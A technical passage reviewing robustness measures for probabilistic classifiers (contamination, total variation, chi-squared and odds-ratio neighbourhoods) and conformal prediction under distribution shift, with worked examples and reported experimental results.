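1. At each leaf, subtract the rival's probability from that of the predicted class, and multiply the result by the leaf's probability for the observed features.
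2. At each split, take the weighted average of the two values below it, using the weights in the neighbourhood that make this average lowest. These are the weights that move as much as possible towards the branch with the lower value.
3. At the root, take the ordinary average over the trees.

The prediction is robust at that radius if the final value is positive for every rival. The procedure can treat one split at a time because the weights at different splits vary independently and a weighted average is lowest when its values are lowest. Bisection then finds the radius at which the final value reaches zero.

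For example, a forest of two trees predicts "ill" for a patient. In the first tree, the patient's leaf gives "ill" a probability of 0.9 and "healthy" 0.1, and the probability of the patient's features in that leaf is 0.5. The leaf's value is therefore $(0.9 - 0.1) \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The branches leading to it have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, so the tree's value is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. The other leaves contribute zero because they cover patients with other features. In the second tree, a single branch of weight 0.4 leads to the patient's leaf, where "ill" has a probability of 0.3, "healthy" 0.7, and the patient's features 0.25. The leaf's value is $(0.3 - 0.7) \times 0.25 = -0.1$, and the tree's value is $0.4 \times (-0.1) = -0.04$.

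The forest's average is 0.04, so it predicts "ill". Contamination reduces the weights that lead to the patient's leaf in the first tree, where illness is more probable, and increases the corresponding weight in the second. The values of the trees become

$$0.12\,(1-\varepsilon)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.1\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.4+\varepsilon\big],$$

which add up to zero at $\varepsilon \approx 0.30$.

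This value does not depend directly on how rare the patient's features are. If those features were half as probable in both leaves, both trees' values would halve and the tie would still occur at 0.30. But in naive Bayes, rarer feature values lower local robustness, as case 2 shows.

Changing only the branch weights cannot change the prediction when all the trees agree. If every tree's leaf for this patient gives "ill" a probability of 0.51 and "healthy" 0.49, "ill" remains more probable whatever positive weights are chosen. The robustness value under contamination is then 1, the highest possible, even though the two classes are almost equally probable. The robustness values of Correia and colleagues do not have this problem, because they also contaminate the leaf distributions.

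### Total variation and chi-squared neighbourhoods

In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock generalised both methods from epsilon-contamination to any kind of local neighbourhood. The calculation keeps the same structure, and only the lowest and highest values of each part change. For naive Bayes, the method takes the lowest probability of each observed feature value under the predicted class and the highest under the rival, multiplies them within each class, and then finds the worst class probabilities given those products. For a forest, the calculation requires only the lowest possible weight of the branch with the higher value.

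They give formulas for three kinds of neighbourhood. If $q$ is the original probability and $\delta$ the radius, the bounds are:

| Neighbourhood | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-contamination | $(1-\delta)\,q$ | $(1-\delta)\,q+\delta$ |
| Total variation | $\max\{0,\; q-\delta\}$ | $\min\{1,\; q+\delta\}$ |
| Chi-squared | $\max\{0,\; q-\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}\}$ | $\min\{1,\; q+\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}\}$ |

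The total variation bounds follow from the definition of total variation, since a radius of $\delta$ lets an amount $\delta$ of probability move from some outcomes to others. For the chi-squared bounds, we write each new probability as $q'(x) = q(x)\,[1+u(x)]$. The relative changes $u$ must average zero under $q$, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of $u^2$, which can be at most $\delta$. The expected value of any function $g$ then changes by the average of $u \times g$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected value cannot fall by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $g$ under $q$. For the probability $q$ of a single outcome, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

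This simple formula stops working when the radius is so large that it would make some probability negative. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) covers these larger radii. De Bock wrote it because he could not find the exact formulas in the literature.

With a radius of 0.1, a probability of 0.2 can range from 0.18 to 0.28 under epsilon-contamination, from 0.10 to 0.30 under total variation, and from about 0.07 to 0.33 under chi-squared divergence. The contamination range is lopsided here because contamination can remove at most a tenth of the original 0.2 but can add up to a tenth of the remaining 0.8.

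Applied to the two cases, the formulas give the following robustness values:

| Neighbourhood | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global contamination | 0.224 | 0.028 |
| Local contamination | 0.248 | 0.093 |
| Local total variation | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| Local chi-squared | 0.124 | 0.024 |

All four rank case 1 above case 2. The ratio between the cases means little, because taking the square root of the chi-squared radius would change the ratio but not the ranking.

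The rankings can also differ. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and one feature. For one item, the observed value has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.001 under B, so the probability of A is 98%. For another item, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.35, so the probability of A is 59%.

| Local neighbourhood | 98% prediction | 59% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-contamination | 0.043 | 0.075 |
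| Total variation | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Chi-squared | 0.034 | 0.007 |

Contamination and total variation rank the nearly even prediction as more robust, while chi-squared divergence ranks the nearly certain one far higher. The difference comes mainly from the probability of 0.001. With a radius of 0.1, this probability can rise to about 0.101 in the first two neighbourhoods but only to 0.011 in the chi-squared neighbourhood, because chi-squared divergence divides each squared change by the original probability.

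The better ranking depends on where the 0.001 comes from. If it was estimated from thousands of examples of class B, it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred unless the distribution has shifted. If it comes from smoothing a zero count in a small class, it could easily be wrong by that much, and the chi-squared neighbourhood understates the risk.

In the forest example, the value is 0.30 under contamination, 0.17 under total variation and 0.12 under chi-squared divergence. On average across 11 benchmark datasets, chi-squared neighbourhoods gave the best ranking of naive Bayes predictions, and total variation neighbourhoods were best for forests. The differences were small, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best neighbourhood.

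### Graphical models, 2014

De Bock and colleagues (2014) computed local robustness for Bayesian networks and Markov random fields, which build a joint distribution from factors that each involve only a few variables. They also considered predicting many variables at once, where the number of alternatives is a serious problem. With 23 yes-or-no variables, there are about 8.4 million possible configurations, and any of the others might become more probable than the one predicted.

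They solved this by working out the worst case factor by factor. For each factor, they compute the largest ratio, within the neighbourhood, of its value for another configuration to its value for the original one. The product of these ratios is the worst case for that configuration, and the prediction is robust if the product is below 1 for every alternative. Because an alternative must differ from the original in at least one variable, they forbid each variable's original value in turn and use a standard algorithm to find the configuration with the highest product. For 23 variables, this takes 23 searches instead of 8.4 million comparisons.

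They tested the method on photographs of 589 posed faces, using a third of them as the test set. The task was to predict which of 23 facial movements, such as raising the cheeks or parting the lips, each face showed. Separate classifiers for the movements were right about 87% of the time, and a Markov random field that also modelled which movements occur together reached about 89%. The median robustness value fell steadily as the number of wrongly predicted movements in a face rose from zero to four.

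In a second experiment, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on 18 public datasets, with ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, and contaminated each part of the model as the 2025 method does. They grouped the predictions by robustness value in steps of 0.01 and found that accuracy clearly rose with robustness. But one would expect accuracy to rise with the classifier's own class probabilities too, and they did not check whether robustness predicted accuracy better than those probabilities.

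### Sum-product networks and forests, 2017 to 2020

A *sum-product network* builds a joint distribution by repeatedly multiplying and averaging simpler ones. The multiplications combine distributions over different variables, and the weighted averages mix distributions over the same variables. Generative trees are a simple special case. In *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2017), Mauá, Cozman and colleagues noted that classifiers built from these networks can be unreliable and overconfident. They replaced the fixed weights in the averages with sets of weights and developed algorithms for common calculations. Testing robustness to simultaneous changes in all the weights is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast in every case, but efficient algorithms exist when there are few classes.

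Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) used these robustness values in *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* to pass a case on to another classifier when the first one's prediction was not robust enough. De Wit, de Campos and colleagues (2019) extended the measure to continuous features in *Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data* and applied it to fraud in online purchases.

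Speed was a problem because these networks often have thousands of nodes. In *Towards Scalable And Robust Sum-Product Networks* (2019), Correia and de Campos stored intermediate results at the nodes to avoid recomputing them, and designed a type of network for classification whose robustness can be computed efficiently. They also related robustness to accuracy, as the 2014 study had done.

Correia and colleagues applied the method to generative forests in 2020. They trained forests of 30 trees on 70% of each of 12 public datasets and computed robustness values for the other 30%. They compared accuracy above and below a series of robustness thresholds and found that more robust predictions were more likely to be correct. Like the 2014 study, theirs did not compare ranking predictions by robustness with ranking them by class probability.

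Correia and colleagues also trained forests on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. The images with the least robust predictions often had irregular shapes, and the forests misclassified them more often. The researchers also looked at robustness together with the probability of the features, $p(f)$. A 9 with an incomplete circle at the top is common but resembles a 4, so it has a high $p(f)$ but low robustness. They attribute this combination to aleatoric uncertainty. A misshapen image can have a low $p(f)$ but high robustness, and they advise against trusting its prediction because the training data contained no similar images.

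That advice conflicts with using robustness alone as a measure of reliability. A forest's robustness value can be high for an unfamiliar item if the trees favour the same class. Global robustness cannot be high for such an item, because it never exceeds $p(f)$.

In another experiment, Correia and colleagues trained forests on either red or white wines and tested how well $p(f)$ distinguished the familiar kind from the unfamiliar one. Its ROC-AUC was 98% whichever wine they used for training. For the highest class probability of an ordinary random forest, the ROC-AUC was 49% with one training wine and 78% with the other. The test did not measure whether the predictions of wine quality were correct, but it suggests that users of a generative forest should look at $p(f)$ as well as the robustness value.

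### A new algorithm for each type of model

One formula gives the global robustness of any generative classifier, but local robustness requires a new algorithm for each type of model, because the worst combination of changes depends on how the model's parts fit together. For naive Bayes, testing one radius takes a single product per rival class. With 20 features, ten classes and ten halvings of the search interval, a computer has to calculate 90 products of 21 factors, which is almost instant. For a generative forest, the algorithm goes through the nodes of all the trees for each rival class and each radius, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the forest. Neither method requires retraining the classifier.

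Other graphical models can need much more computation. The 2014 algorithm takes as long as finding the most probable configuration once for each variable, and in densely connected models a single search can take exponential time. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in calculating the highest and lowest probabilities in Bayesian networks whose parameters may vary. Exact methods work well only for small networks and some special cases, while approximate methods usually cannot guarantee that the true value lies within their bounds. The paper translates the problem into one on a *probabilistic circuit*, a type of model that includes sum-product networks, where the calculation is manageable.

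*PeTeR* (2026), a more recent paper on these circuits, adjusts a circuit's parameters after training so that it copes better with corrupted data. The paper tests this on seven datasets with between 16 and 1,000 yes-or-no variables, using test items in which up to five variables have changed. Like distributionally robust training, this method produces a different model and does not grade individual predictions.

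Local robustness has not been applied to deep image classifiers. In 2025, Detavernier and De Bock listed deep models and continuous features as future work, and their September 2026 paper covers only naive Bayes and generative forests with discrete features. One cannot contaminate the weights inside a network such as ResNet-50 in the same way, because they are not probabilities that add up to 1. But the network outputs class probabilities, which one can perturb without knowing anything about its structure.

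## A robustness score for any classifier that outputs probabilities

At the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Lassance and De Bock presented a robustness value that depends only on a classifier's class probabilities. If $p_1$ is the highest of these probabilities for an item and $p_2$ the second highest, the value is

$$r = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

A prediction with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore has a value of about 0.57, whether the probabilities come from naive Bayes, a random forest or a neural network.

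Earlier robustness values apply to fewer classifiers. Global robustness requires a joint distribution and is typically zero for continuous features, while local robustness requires a separate algorithm for each type of model.

### Measuring distance by odds

The new value comes from the same definition as the others, with a different measure of distance between distributions. The odds of an event $A$ against an event $B$ are $P(A)/P(B)$. Suppose the learned distribution gives "ill with a fever" a probability of 0.3 and "healthy with a fever" 0.1, so that the odds are three to one. If another distribution gives both events a probability of 0.2, the odds have changed by a factor of three. Lassance and De Bock take the largest factor by which the odds between any two events change,

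$$R(P,Q) = \sup_{A,B}\; \frac{P(A)/P(B)}{Q(A)/Q(B)},$$

and define the distance as $1 - 1/R$. It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as the largest change in odds grows without limit.

Computing $R$ requires checking only individual outcomes, not every pair of events. For each outcome (a combination of class and features), let $L$ be its probability under $Q$ divided by its probability under $P$. Then $R$ is the largest value of $L$ divided by the smallest. Grouping outcomes into a larger event $A$ cannot give a more extreme ratio, because $Q(A)/P(A)$ is a weighted average of the values of $L$ within $A$. With continuous features, the same calculation works on probability densities.

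This kind of neighbourhood was already known in imprecise probabilities as the constant odds ratio model, which Walley interpreted in terms of gambling. It lets small probabilities rise much less than epsilon-contamination does. With a radius of 0.1, the odds can change by a factor of at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. A probability of 0.001 can therefore rise only to about 0.0011, whereas contamination with the same radius can raise it to about 0.101.

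### Why only the top two classes count

The proof has two halves, and the earlier two-case example illustrates both. In each case, the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.875 and class B 0.125, so the odds are seven to one.

No change with $R$ below 7 can overturn the prediction, because the odds of A against B stay above one. If there were other classes, they could not overtake A either, because A's odds against each of them would start at seven to one or higher.

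The other half of the proof constructs a distribution with $R$ exactly 7 that produces a tie. It multiplies every joint probability of the predicted class by one constant, $\lambda_-$, and every joint probability of the runner-up by a larger one, $\lambda_+$, and leaves all other classes alone. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the overall proportions of the two classes and $\rho = p_1/p_2$, the constants are

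$$\lambda_- = \frac{\pi_1+\pi_2}{\pi_1+\rho\,\pi_2}, \qquad \lambda_+ = \rho\,\lambda_-.$$

These factors keep the total probability at 1. In the example, $\pi_1 = 0.6$, $\pi_2 = 0.4$ and $\rho = 7$, so $\lambda_-$ is about 0.294 and $\lambda_+$ is about 2.059. A's share falls from 60% to about 18%, and B's share rises from 40% to about 82%. The joint probabilities of both classes become 0.099 in case 1 and 0.0099 in case 2. Both predictions reach a tie at $R = 7$, so both have a robustness value of $1 - 1/7$, or 0.857.

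This minimal change is a pure label shift, since the features keep their distribution within each class. With discrete features, changing the class proportions only among items with exactly the observed features can produce a tie at the same distance, by multiplying A's joint probability by 0.571 and B's by 4. That change would affect 38.4% of all items in case 1 and 3.8% in case 2, but $R$ is 7 in both. The distance depends on how much the odds change, not on how many items the change affects, which is why the rarity of the features no longer matters.

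This removes some of the odd behaviour of global robustness. Recording age in single years instead of decades leaves the odds-ratio value of case 1 at 0.857. Adding a feature that is independent of the class doesn't change the value either, although it lowers both global and local robustness.

The low global robustness of case 2 gave some indication that its estimates might rest on very few examples, but odds-ratio robustness gives no such warning unless the class probabilities themselves reflect the shortage of data. In the previous section, one item's 98% prediction depended on an estimated probability of 0.001 for its feature value under the other class. Its odds-ratio robustness is 0.98, compared with 0.30 for the item with a 59% prediction. If the 0.001 came from smoothing a zero count in a small class, the value of 0.98 is far too reassuring.

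### The ranking is familiar when there are two classes

With two classes, the second-highest probability is one minus the highest. Writing $q$ for the highest, the value becomes

$$r = 1 - \frac{1-q}{q} = 2 - \frac{1}{q},$$

which always rises with $q$. The score therefore ranks predictions exactly as the highest class probability does, and so also as the margin and entropy do. A hospital that sorts patients into "ill" and "healthy" and checks the least reliable 10% of predictions by hand would check the same patients whichever of these scores it used. Any evidence that the odds-ratio score ranks predictions better than these uncertainty scores has to come from problems with three or more classes.

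The table shows two predictions for which the rankings differ.

| | Prediction X | Prediction Y |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.62, 0.36, 0.02 |
| Highest probability | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Margin | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Entropy | 1.50 bits | 1.07 bits |
| Odds-ratio robustness | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Prediction Y is more certain than X on all three uncertainty scores, but X is more robust because its predicted class is twice as probable as either of the other classes, while Y's is only 1.72 times as probable as the second most probable class.

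If the class probabilities are correct, the uncertainty scores rank X and Y better, because the prediction for Y is right 62% of the time and the one for X only half the time. Ranking by the highest probability is then optimal, a classical result that *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) repeats. However, if the test distribution shifts the odds between the top two classes by a factor of 1.8 in favour of the runner-up, the best prediction changes for Y but not for X. The argument for the odds-ratio score therefore assumes that the probabilities are wrong by unknown amounts.

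### Raw scores, overconfidence and calibration

For neural networks, this ranking was already in use. A network first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class and then usually turns these into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The ratio of the top two probabilities is therefore

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\,z_1 - z_2},$$

so ranking by odds-ratio robustness is the same as ranking by the gap between the two highest raw scores. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, proposed this gap as a confidence score for deciding which predictions to pass to a person. They report that scores of this kind were more reliable than the usual ones on a variety of tasks, including under moderate shifts. Their motivation was practical, and the robustness result adds an interpretation of what the gap measures.

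Liang and colleagues object to ranking by the highest probability because the ranking depends on the scale of the raw scores. If X and Y came from a network whose raw scores were six times as large, their highest probabilities would be 97.0% and 96.3%, and X would move ahead of Y. The gap ranks X first at either scale. The two rankings agree when probability is concentrated on two classes, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that both are then optimal for a calibrated classifier.

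The values themselves do depend on scale, so an overconfident model appears more robust than it should. This is a reason to calibrate its probabilities first. For example, if a two-class network assigns a probability of 99% to a prediction, the prediction's robustness value is 0.990. If temperature scaling halves the network's raw scores, the probability falls to 90.9% and the value to 0.899. However, temperature scaling divides all the gaps between raw scores by the same constant, so it cannot change how this score ranks one network's predictions. This calibration matters when someone interprets the value as a distance or compares values from different models. Even then, a model calibrated at the first hospital may be overconfident at the second.

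*One Score, Two Decisions*, by Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), shows where the gap helps and where it fails on Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms. The top-ranked answer was right 13.3% of the time for patients with ultra-rare diseases, and 29.0% of the time for the 10% of these patients with the largest gap. The top raw score gave no usable way to select cases.

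The gap did badly at detecting whether the right answer was among the candidates. It was the worst of the three signals that Jiang and colleagues compared after removing relevant documents from a collection of scientific abstracts. Raw scores can be high or low for all candidates at once, and this shared level may indicate whether any of them fits. Subtracting one score from another cancels the shared level, and so does the softmax formula. A network trained to recognize only animals and vehicles may therefore give a photograph of a house number a high robustness value, if one class fits badly and the others fit even worse.

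They also prove that unlabelled scores are not enough to determine whether the gap or the top score will select better. Their proof gives two situations with identical scores and the same overall accuracy. In one, the answers with large gaps are correct, and in the other, those with high top scores are. Telling the two situations apart requires labels or other information.

### Choosing between two classifiers

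Besides identifying predictions to reject, robustness values can help decide which of several classifiers to use for each item. Conaty and colleagues had already used robustness to pass cases from one classifier to another. Lassance and De Bock start with the two models that are most accurate on a validation set, a labelled set that neither model has trained on. The more accurate model is $M_1$ and the other is $M_2$, and their robustness values for an item are $r_1$ and $r_2$. They use $M_1$ unless $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The choice matters only when the models predict different classes.

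There are two ways to set the threshold $t$. RS-D, the direct rule, picks the $t$ that gives the combined classifier the highest accuracy on the validation set. RS-I, the indirect rule, picks the $t$ that gives $M_2$ the largest accuracy advantage over $M_1$ on the validation items above $t$.

Suppose $r_2/r_1$ is above 1.5 for 60 validation patients, and $M_2$ classifies 6 more of them correctly than $M_1$, an advantage of 10 percentage points. For 10 of these patients the ratio is above 4, and $M_2$ classifies 3 more correctly, an advantage of 30 points. Of these two thresholds, RS-D picks 1.5 because it adds more correct predictions, and RS-I picks 4 because the percentage-point advantage is larger. RS-I therefore tends to switch models less often.

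Dividing the robustness values favours switching to $M_2$ when $M_1$ is almost undecided. Suppose there are two classes, and for one patient $M_1$ predicts one class with probability 51% while $M_2$ predicts the other with probability 60%. The robustness values are 0.039 and 0.333, a ratio of 8.5. For another patient, the probabilities are 60% and 99%, and the ratio is only 3.0. With a threshold of 5, the combined classifier would use $M_2$ only for the first patient, about whom $M_2$ is much less sure. With two classes, odds-ratio robustness and the highest probability rank a single model's predictions identically, but dividing one model's score by the other's can give different results depending on which score is used.

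Lassance and De Bock tested both rules on 15 public datasets with between 569 and 45,312 items. The candidate models were gradient boosting, random forests and XGBoost, all of which combine many decision trees. They repeated each experiment on 15 random splits, with 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The baseline used the single best model, the one with the highest validation accuracy, for every item. They also ran four existing selection methods, which judge the models by their performance on validation items with features similar to those of the item being classified. META-DES was the strongest of these on uncorrupted data.

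To imitate distribution shift, they then randomly changed a share of the labels in the training and validation sets and left the test labels correct. The table shows on how many of the 15 datasets each method had a higher average accuracy than the single best model. The last two columns give the average difference in accuracy over all 15 datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Labels corrupted | RS-D better | RS-I better | META-DES better | RS-D, average difference | RS-I, average difference |
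|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 10 | −0.02 points | +0.03 points |
| 5% | 9 | 12 | 6 | +0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 6 | +0.11 points | +0.02 points |
| 20% | 11 | 11 | 8 | +0.25 points | +0.09 points |

The rules beat the single best model on most datasets, but only slightly. Without corruption, only one of the 30 differences is larger than half a percentage point, and it is a loss. RS-D's largest gain was 0.46 points, on diabetes data with about 115 patients in each test set, or about one extra correct prediction in every two test sets. Its largest loss was 1.4 points, on a vowel-recognition task where the random forest was right 95.6% of the time and the next best model 90.0%, so switching away from the forest was usually a mistake. On the same task, RS-I lost 0.4 points and META-DES lost 3.0.

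The win counts are not overwhelming either. If switching models were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, a method would win on at least 10 of 15 about 15% of the time and on at least 11 about 6% of the time. The results with corrupted labels are somewhat stronger, since RS-I beat the single best model on 11 or 12 datasets at every level of corruption, while the existing methods mostly fell behind it. But random label errors are a mild kind of shift, because they make the training data noisier without changing which class is most probable for most items, unlike a move to a hospital where the same symptoms usually have a different cause.

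The experiments also do not show whether this task requires the robustness value. Lassance and De Bock suggest that uncertainty scores could serve the same purpose, but they did not test their two rules with the highest class probability in its place.

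## What a robustness value guarantees

Lassance and De Bock state a guarantee for any measure of distance that follows directly from the definition of a robustness value. If the distance between the test distribution and the learned distribution is smaller than a prediction's robustness value, both distributions give the same prediction. The classifier's prediction is then the most probable class under the test distribution, which is the best prediction anyone can make from the features.

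Case 1 of the earlier example has a global robustness of 0.224. Class A is therefore the most probable class for items with those features if the test distribution is a mixture that gives the learned distribution a weight of more than 77.6%, whatever the rest of the mixture is.

Even the best prediction can be wrong almost half the time with two classes, and almost 90% of the time with ten. Lassance and De Bock therefore call highly robust predictions reliable only if the test distribution itself allows reliable predictions.

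Someone who knew the distance between the two distributions could say more. Suppose there are two classes, the odds-ratio robustness is $r$ and the odds-ratio distance is $d$, which is less than $r$. The classifier's odds for its predicted class are $1/(1-r)$, and the shift can reduce them by a factor of at most $1/(1-d)$, so the true odds are at least

$$\frac{1-d}{1-r}.$$

For the prediction with a robustness of 0.857 and odds of seven to one, a distance $d$ of 0.5 leaves odds of at least 3.5 to one, or a probability of at least 78%. At a distance of 0.8, the minimum probability falls to 58%. But nobody can calculate $d$, or confirm that it is less than $r$, without knowing the test distribution.

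### How often the premise can hold

With global contamination, the test distribution lies within radius $\varepsilon$ only if it gives every combination of class and features at least $1-\varepsilon$ times its learned probability. This is hard to satisfy when robustness values are small. A prediction's global robustness never exceeds the probability of its observed features, which may be 1 in 1,000 or far less with 22 yes-or-no features.

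Suppose that 30% of patients are ill in the learned distribution, but the true figure where the classifier is used is 29%. At least one combination that includes illness must then have lost at least a thirtieth of its probability, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.033. This one-point difference in the disease rate makes the premise false for every prediction with a robustness below 0.033, including all those whose features have a probability of 1 in 1,000.

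Smoothing makes this problem worse because it gives some probability to every combination of features, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. The test distribution gives these combinations zero probability, so the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the neighbourhood includes the test distribution is 1. Global robustness is at most one half, so the premise fails for every prediction.

Contamination is also asymmetric. In the artificial problem of Detavernier and De Bock, the training distribution is a mixture of the test distribution and a random one, with a weight of up to 0.4 on the random one. The training distribution is therefore within 0.4 of the test distribution, but the guarantee requires the test distribution to be within $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. Suppose the weight is 0.4 and a combination has a probability of 0.001 under the test distribution and 0.009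 under the random one. Its probability in training is then $0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.009 = 0.0042$. The test probability is only 24% of that, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 0.76, even for a classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly.

Local robustness for naive Bayes has a different problem, which is that every distribution in the neighbourhood is itself naive Bayes. If some ill patients have both fever and chills and the rest have neither, no naive Bayes distribution describes ill patients correctly, so the premise that the true distribution lies in the neighbourhood fails at every radius. Detavernier and De Bock deliberately broke this premise by using a test distribution that is 70% naive Bayes and 30% random, so its features are not independent within each class.

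The odds-ratio distance reaches its maximum of 1 when some event is possible under one distribution and impossible under the other. This happens, for example, if a hospital that has never treated children opens a children's ward. It can also happen without any change in the data. A neural network that uses softmax gives every class a positive probability, but a clear photograph of a truck has no chance of showing a cat. The odds of "cat" against "truck" are then positive under the network and zero in reality, so the ratio between them is infinite and the distance is 1. The robustness values of such a network are always below 1, so the guarantee covers none of its predictions.

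All these conditions apply to the whole distribution, but a single prediction needs less. The prediction for Case 1 stays the same if the odds of A against B fall by a factor of less than seven among items with the same features, whatever happens to other items. This weaker condition is much more plausible. However, checking it requires labelled items with those features from where the classifier is used, and anyone who has enough of them can count which class is more common.

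### What this means for ranking

Detavernier and De Bock see it as an advantage that their method avoids the question of which radius is correct. This is reasonable if the purpose is to rank predictions. For example, a hospital that checks the least robust 10% of its predictions by hand only needs those predictions to be wrong more often than the others.

The guarantee partly supports ranking predictions by robustness value, because any test distribution close enough for it to cover a prediction with a value of 0.1 is also close enough for it to cover one with a value of 0.3. But the second prediction is not necessarily more likely to be correct, since it may concern a patient whose features make the possible diagnoses almost equally likely. And if the test distribution is outside both neighbourhoods, as the examples above suggest is common, the more robust prediction may fail while the less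 robust one holds. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness values rank predictions well.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* has a guarantee that does not require knowing the test distribution, provided that the new data come from the same source as some labelled data. Like a credal classifier, it returns a set of classes.

1. Train a classifier and set aside $n$ labelled items that it has not seen, the *calibration set*.
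2. Give each calibration item a score that is high when the classifier did badly on it, such as one minus the probability of the true class.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and find the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
4. For a new item, return every class whose score is no higher than this threshold.

With 19 calibration patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If a new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true class is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among all 20 scores. It is no higher than the threshold in 18 of those 20 ranks, so the set contains the true class with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. With $n$ calibration patients, the probability is at least $1-\alpha$, and at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ if no two scores are equal.

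This guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, because a bad classifier has high scores and so returns larger sets. It assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the calibration items and the new item is equally likely.

The 90% in the conformal guarantee is an average over all patients. If a tenth of patients have rare diseases, and the sets contain the true class for only 45% of them but for 95% of patients with common diseases, the average is still 90%. A doctor therefore cannot use the guarantee to judge how much to trust the set for an individual patient, whereas a robustness value applies to a single prediction.

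### Small calibration sets

The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, but a hospital normally has only one. With 19 calibration patients, the share of future patients whose prediction set contains the true class has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets. This share is below 90% for 42% of calibration sets and below 80% for 8% of them. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation is 0.9 points.

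Two papers from December 2025 examine this problem. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds in simulations that the standard bounds describe actual coverage well with 1,000 calibration points but are of little use when the calibration set is small. It proposes a different rule for choosing the threshold. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether the standard guarantee is relevant to doctors, because it holds even for tiny calibration sets, although an unlucky one can give poor coverage. It recommends a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets rather than on average.

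Such a guarantee needs more data. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that its prediction sets contain the true class for at least 90% of future patients. The most cautious threshold available is the highest calibration score. It is too low only if all $n$ scores fall in the lowest 90% of the population's scores, which has probability $0.9^n$. This drops below 5% at $n = 29$. With 50 labelled patients in total, that leaves 21 for training, and a classifier trained on so few will probably need large sets. So when data are scarce, conformal prediction remains valid but becomes less informative.

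### Conformal prediction under shift

If the new data come from a different distribution than the calibration set, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) tested this with CIFAR-10 in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*. They calibrated ensembles on clean photographs, with a target coverage of 90%, and then added random noise to the test photographs. They compared prediction sets built from the ensemble's average probabilities with sets built from the credal set spanned by its members.

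| Noise level, from 0 to 5 | Average probabilities: coverage | Classes per set | Credal set: coverage | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.01 | 90% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.31 | 87% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.56 | 60% | 2.08 |
| 5 | 38% | 1.53 | 48% | 2.10 |

The credal version did better because its sets grew more when the networks disagreed, but it still missed the true class more than half the time under heavy noise. A user could not have told from the sets alone that coverage was 48% or 38% instead of the 90% target.

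Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee if the shift is a known covariate shift. Every item, whether calibration or new, gets a weight equal to the probability of its features where the classifier is used, divided by their probability in the calibration population. The threshold is the lowest score such that the calibration items at or below it hold at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, which includes the new item's weight.

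Suppose a calibration set has 80 young patients and 20 old ones, in the same proportions as the population it came from, and a new hospital treats equal numbers of both. Young patients get a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and old ones $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. Weighting reduces precision. By the usual measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, these 100 patients are equivalent to only 64 unweighted ones. If a new patient's type is so rare in the calibration population that the patient's own weight exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the total, the method has to return every class.

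The weights must also be correct, but in practice they are estimated from unlabelled data, so the guarantee is approximate. Weighting does not help with concept shift. If the two hospitals in the earlier example have the same mix of patients, every weight is 1 and the sets don't change, even though 90% of patients with certain features are ill at one hospital and only 40% at the other.

When the kind of shift is unknown, one can assume a limit on its size. If the test distribution is an epsilon-contamination of the calibration distribution, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the new items still follows the old distribution, so coverage is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times its original value. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, calibrating at 94.7% guarantees 90% coverage after the shift. The same approach works for other distances. Under total variation, coverage can fall by at most the radius, so a radius of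 0.05 requires calibrating at 95%. For a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the formula for the lowest probability in the previous sections gives a calibration level of about 96.1%. Calibrating at a higher level makes the prediction sets larger, and with a contamination or total variation radius of 0.1 or more, only returning every class can guarantee 90% coverage.

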